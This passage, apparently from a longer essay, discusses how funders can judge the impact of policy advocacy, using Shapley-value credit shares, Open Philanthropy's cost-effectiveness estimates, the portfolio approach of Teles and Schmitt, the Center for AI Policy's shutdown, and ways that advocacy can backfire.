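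Shapley values are better for adding up results across funders. Suppose a law needed the work of two groups, and two foundations each gave $1 million to a different one. Each foundation can truthfully report that its $1 million made the difference, but adding the reports together would count two laws for $2 million instead of one. Shapley values give each foundation credit for half a law, so the total is correct. When several funders can coordinate, they should first compare the cost of the whole coalition with the value of the law, and use Shapley values only to divide the cost.

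The shares depend on who counts as a participant. If the sponsor and the governor were also necessary, each of the two groups gets a quarter instead of a half. The calculation also requires judging, for each possible combination of participants, whether the law would have passed with only those participants. The seven claimants in the imagined state form 128 combinations, and the result is known for only one of them.

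### One funder's figures

GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator, looked for research on the average return from philanthropy aimed at policy. After asking several experts, including Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, it concluded that it would not find a systematic study across many such efforts. It also noticed that the largest claims of impact were generally the hardest to evaluate.

Funders have made estimates anyway. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) gives simplified versions of real ones, with the grantees' names changed. One grantee spent $1 million over two years on campaigns to make companies treat chickens better. The companies' promises covered about 34 million animals alive at any time. Open Philanthropy gave the group 10 per cent of the credit for global promises and 80 per cent for national ones, because the group had led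 the national campaigns. It then deducted a further share, usually 40 to 60 per cent for new promises, to account for the work of getting companies to keep them. That left 5.4 million animals, 16 per cent of the original number.

Staff chose the credit shares rather than calculating them as Shapley values, and Open Philanthropy calls such choices "highly uncertain judgment calls". In this case, only campaigners were pressing the companies. Sponsors, officials and industry lobbyists also shape a law, so a group's share of the credit for one would be even harder to judge.

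A second estimate concerns a handheld scanner that finds lead in paint, which helps only if governments adopt it and enforce their rules. The grant would pay to validate the method and train one government's staff. Open Philanthropy's calculation went like this:

1. There is a 50 per cent chance that the scanner becomes an accepted method.
2. Countries with 20 per cent of the lead problem in poorer countries then use it.
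3. Paint causes 5 per cent of the problem, and the scanner removes 32 per cent of that part.
4. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.16 per cent cut in the total burden, worth about $3.6 billion a year.
5. Developing the method earns 10 per cent of the credit, and the regulators and advocates who get it used earn the rest.
6. The grant brings the method forward by eight years, and the funder takes 80 per cent of the credit for its development.

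The result is $2.3 billion in benefits for about $350,000, a return of roughly 6,500 to 1. Each dollar of benefit represents the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The funder's minimum return is about 2,000 to 1. Open Philanthropy reports that the grant still meets this minimum if any single estimate moves to the pessimistic end of its range, but two pessimistic estimates together can bring the return below it. If the method received 5 per cent of the credit and countries with only 10 per cent of the problem adopted it, the return would be about 1,600 to 1.

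The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, keeps the same bar in *Cost-Effectiveness*. It would accept either a near-certain return of 3,000 to 1 or a 10 per cent chance of 30,000 to 1, because the expected value is the same. It also warns that cost-effectiveness models can undervalue policy change because the benefits are hard to measure.

The bar is for grants in global health and wellbeing, but it shows how valuable a funder must believe a law to be. The invented $2 million campaign would have to produce $4 billion in expected benefits to clear it. If the campaign raises the chance of passage by 5 percentage points, the law must be worth $80 billion, or 800,000 years of healthy life at the funder's rate of $100,000 a year. If it adds only 1 point, the law must be worth 4 million years of healthy life. A frontier AI law could be worth that much if it made a catastrophe slightly less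 likely. But the foundation would be relying on a guess about the catastrophe, and its evidence about who drafted the bill would hardly affect whether the grant cleared the bar.

### Judging the portfolio and the organisation

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt proposed that funders stop trying to judge single grants. They recommended "spread betting", which means supporting many organisations, strategies and even issues, and judging the total return over the longest feasible period. Most of the effort will seem wasted, but nobody can know in advance which part will matter. Funders lose as much by avoiding an odd strategy that would have worked as by backing one that fails.

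Teles and Schmitt also wanted funders to assess each organisation's strategic capacity, meaning its ability to read political changes, understand opponents and adapt. An organisation that keeps losing young staff to more prominent groups may be training people for the whole field. They praised conservative foundations whose staff spent much of their time reading what grantees wrote instead of asking them for reports and metrics.

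The proposal suits advocacy because a funder learns very little from one grant and one failed bill. But a funder can also use it to excuse failure for a long time. If a foundation makes 20 grants, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a law that would otherwise have failed, there is a 36 per cent chance that none succeeds. A foundation whose grantees are useless will see the same result, and can say that it is waiting for its one big success. With 60 grants at the same odds, the chance that none succeeds is below 5 per cent, but making that many grants could take decades. This also assumes that the foundation can recognise which laws its grants produced.

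Teles and Schmitt use the investors' term "alpha", meaning above-average returns, to describe what a funder should look for in its portfolio. Investors can look up the stock market's average return, but GiveWell's search suggests that nobody knew the average return on advocacy, so a foundation has no benchmark for comparison.

A foundation can still adopt the proposal if it decides in advance what would count against it. For example, it might commit to closing the programme on a set date unless independent evaluators have by then found good evidence that at least two of its 20 grantees changed a provision of a law. It can also test claims about capacity. A group that adapts well should have dated records of changing its plans soon after a shock, and officials outside its usual contacts should mention the group before the evaluator does.

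### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strict rules on the most advanced AI. According to its website, CAIP stopped most operations in June 2025 for lack of money and laid off most of its staff. To restart, it wanted about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or about $900,000 in total.

Its staff have since argued that funders concerned with AI safety spend far too little on advocacy. They say that good proposals need advocates to reach Congress, and that the movement has about three researchers for every advocate. A former staff member estimated that direct advocacy received less than 3 per cent of spending on AI safety, though they thought the true share could be from 1 to 15 per cent. CAIP's director also complained that funders had no written criteria and never told him what results they expected.

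CAIP reported that it had held 406 meetings with congressional staff in about two years, that three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills, and that three had cited its support in press releases. The meetings show that CAIP had access, and the press releases show that sponsors found its endorsement useful. The edits are the best evidence of influence, but CAIP kept the offices' names confidential, so outsiders can't compare the drafts, and none of the three bills passed. The former staff member conceded that nobody really knew what CAIP's impact had been.

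The funders published little about their reasons. The director says some told him that other opportunities looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective route, or that third parties had advised against CAIP. Its former staff acknowledge that it hired too quickly, disagreed internally about strategy and lost two founding members early. Sceptics of advocacy also worry that a clumsy group can make an issue partisan or use up legislators' time. American tax law makes it hard for some foundations to pay for lobbying.

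Open Philanthropy turned CAIP down but made large grants to another Washington advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a guide to non-profits that can lobby freely.

One funder told CAIP that it considered how much good a group's favoured laws would do and how close they had come to passing. This is a poor test of influence, because a bill can come close to passing without the group's help. CAIP's director replied that its laws were less likely to pass but would do much more good. That could be right. Raising the chance of a strong law by 0.1 percentage points does as much expected good as raising the chance of a law worth a fiftieth as much by 5 percentage points. But no evaluation could distinguish 0.1 percentage points from zero, so a funder would have to take it on trust that the group had any effect.

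The low share of money going to advocacy may mean that good opportunities are going unfunded, or that funders looked and found few. CAIP's staff have a stronger case for written criteria, which would have shown whether the dispute was about CAIP's competence, its proposals or lobbying in general. But the measures its director suggested, such as meetings and press mentions, would mostly reward activity rather than influence. On the public evidence, a funder could reasonably have declined to support CAIP, but its closure is almost no evidence of whether lobbying Congress on AI works. Funders would also be wrong to treat ControlAI's count of signatures as proof that it does.

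### Counting the harm

Advocacy can harm its own cause, a possibility the calculations so far leave out. Evaluators who look only for influence may record that harm as a success.

A weak law can block a stronger one. Teles and Schmitt warn that incremental laws often exhaust the grassroots groups that would have to keep pushing. Suppose a strong AI law is worth 100 points and a weak one 20, and at most one of them will pass. A campaign for the weak law raises its chance of passing from 10 to 40 per cent but cuts the strong law's from 15 to 8 per cent. The campaign therefore lowers the expected value from 17 points to 16.

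| | Weak law | Strong law | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the campaign | 10% × 20 = 2 | 15% × 100 = 15 | 17 |
| With the campaign | 40% × 20 = 8 | 8% × 100 = 8 | 16 |

Even if the campaigners could prove that they quadrupled the weak law's chance of passing, the funder would still have paid to make things slightly worse. But a weak law can also encourage stronger ones. State welfare reforms in the 1980s and early 1990s encouraged more ambitious national changes, and Illinois's frontier AI law was stricter than the Californian one it followed.

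Backlash can spread beyond the original issue. Teles and Schmitt describe how American campaigns for charter schools and performance pay, which teachers' unions often opposed, helped create an image of those unions as powerful and unwilling to compromise. That image grew into hostility towards all public employees' unions, which was expressed in proposals such as ending collective bargaining in Wisconsin. A funder who supported both school reform and organised labour would have had to count this as a harm.

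Some AI safety advocates believe that working closely with the Biden administration turned Republicans against their cause. CAIP's director thinks Republicans mostly disliked regulation and wanted to reject Biden's policies in general, though he also thought relying on the October 2023 executive order, which had no Republican support, was a mistake. An evaluator could look for Republican legislators who were open to AI rules before the order and ask what changed their minds.

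Campaigns can also lead opponents to organise. If a campaign raises one bill's chance of passing from 25 to 30 per cent but prompts companies to form a coalition that cuts the next bill's chance from 20 to 14 per cent, the expected number of laws falls from 0.45 to 0.44. Claims of harm need the same evidence as claims of success, because companies facing regulation would probably have organised eventually anyway. Suppose a trade association opened an office in the state capital six months after the safety group's first bill. A budget for the office approved before the bill appeared would show that the bill didn't prompt the move, while a memo to members giving the bill as the reason would suggest that it did.
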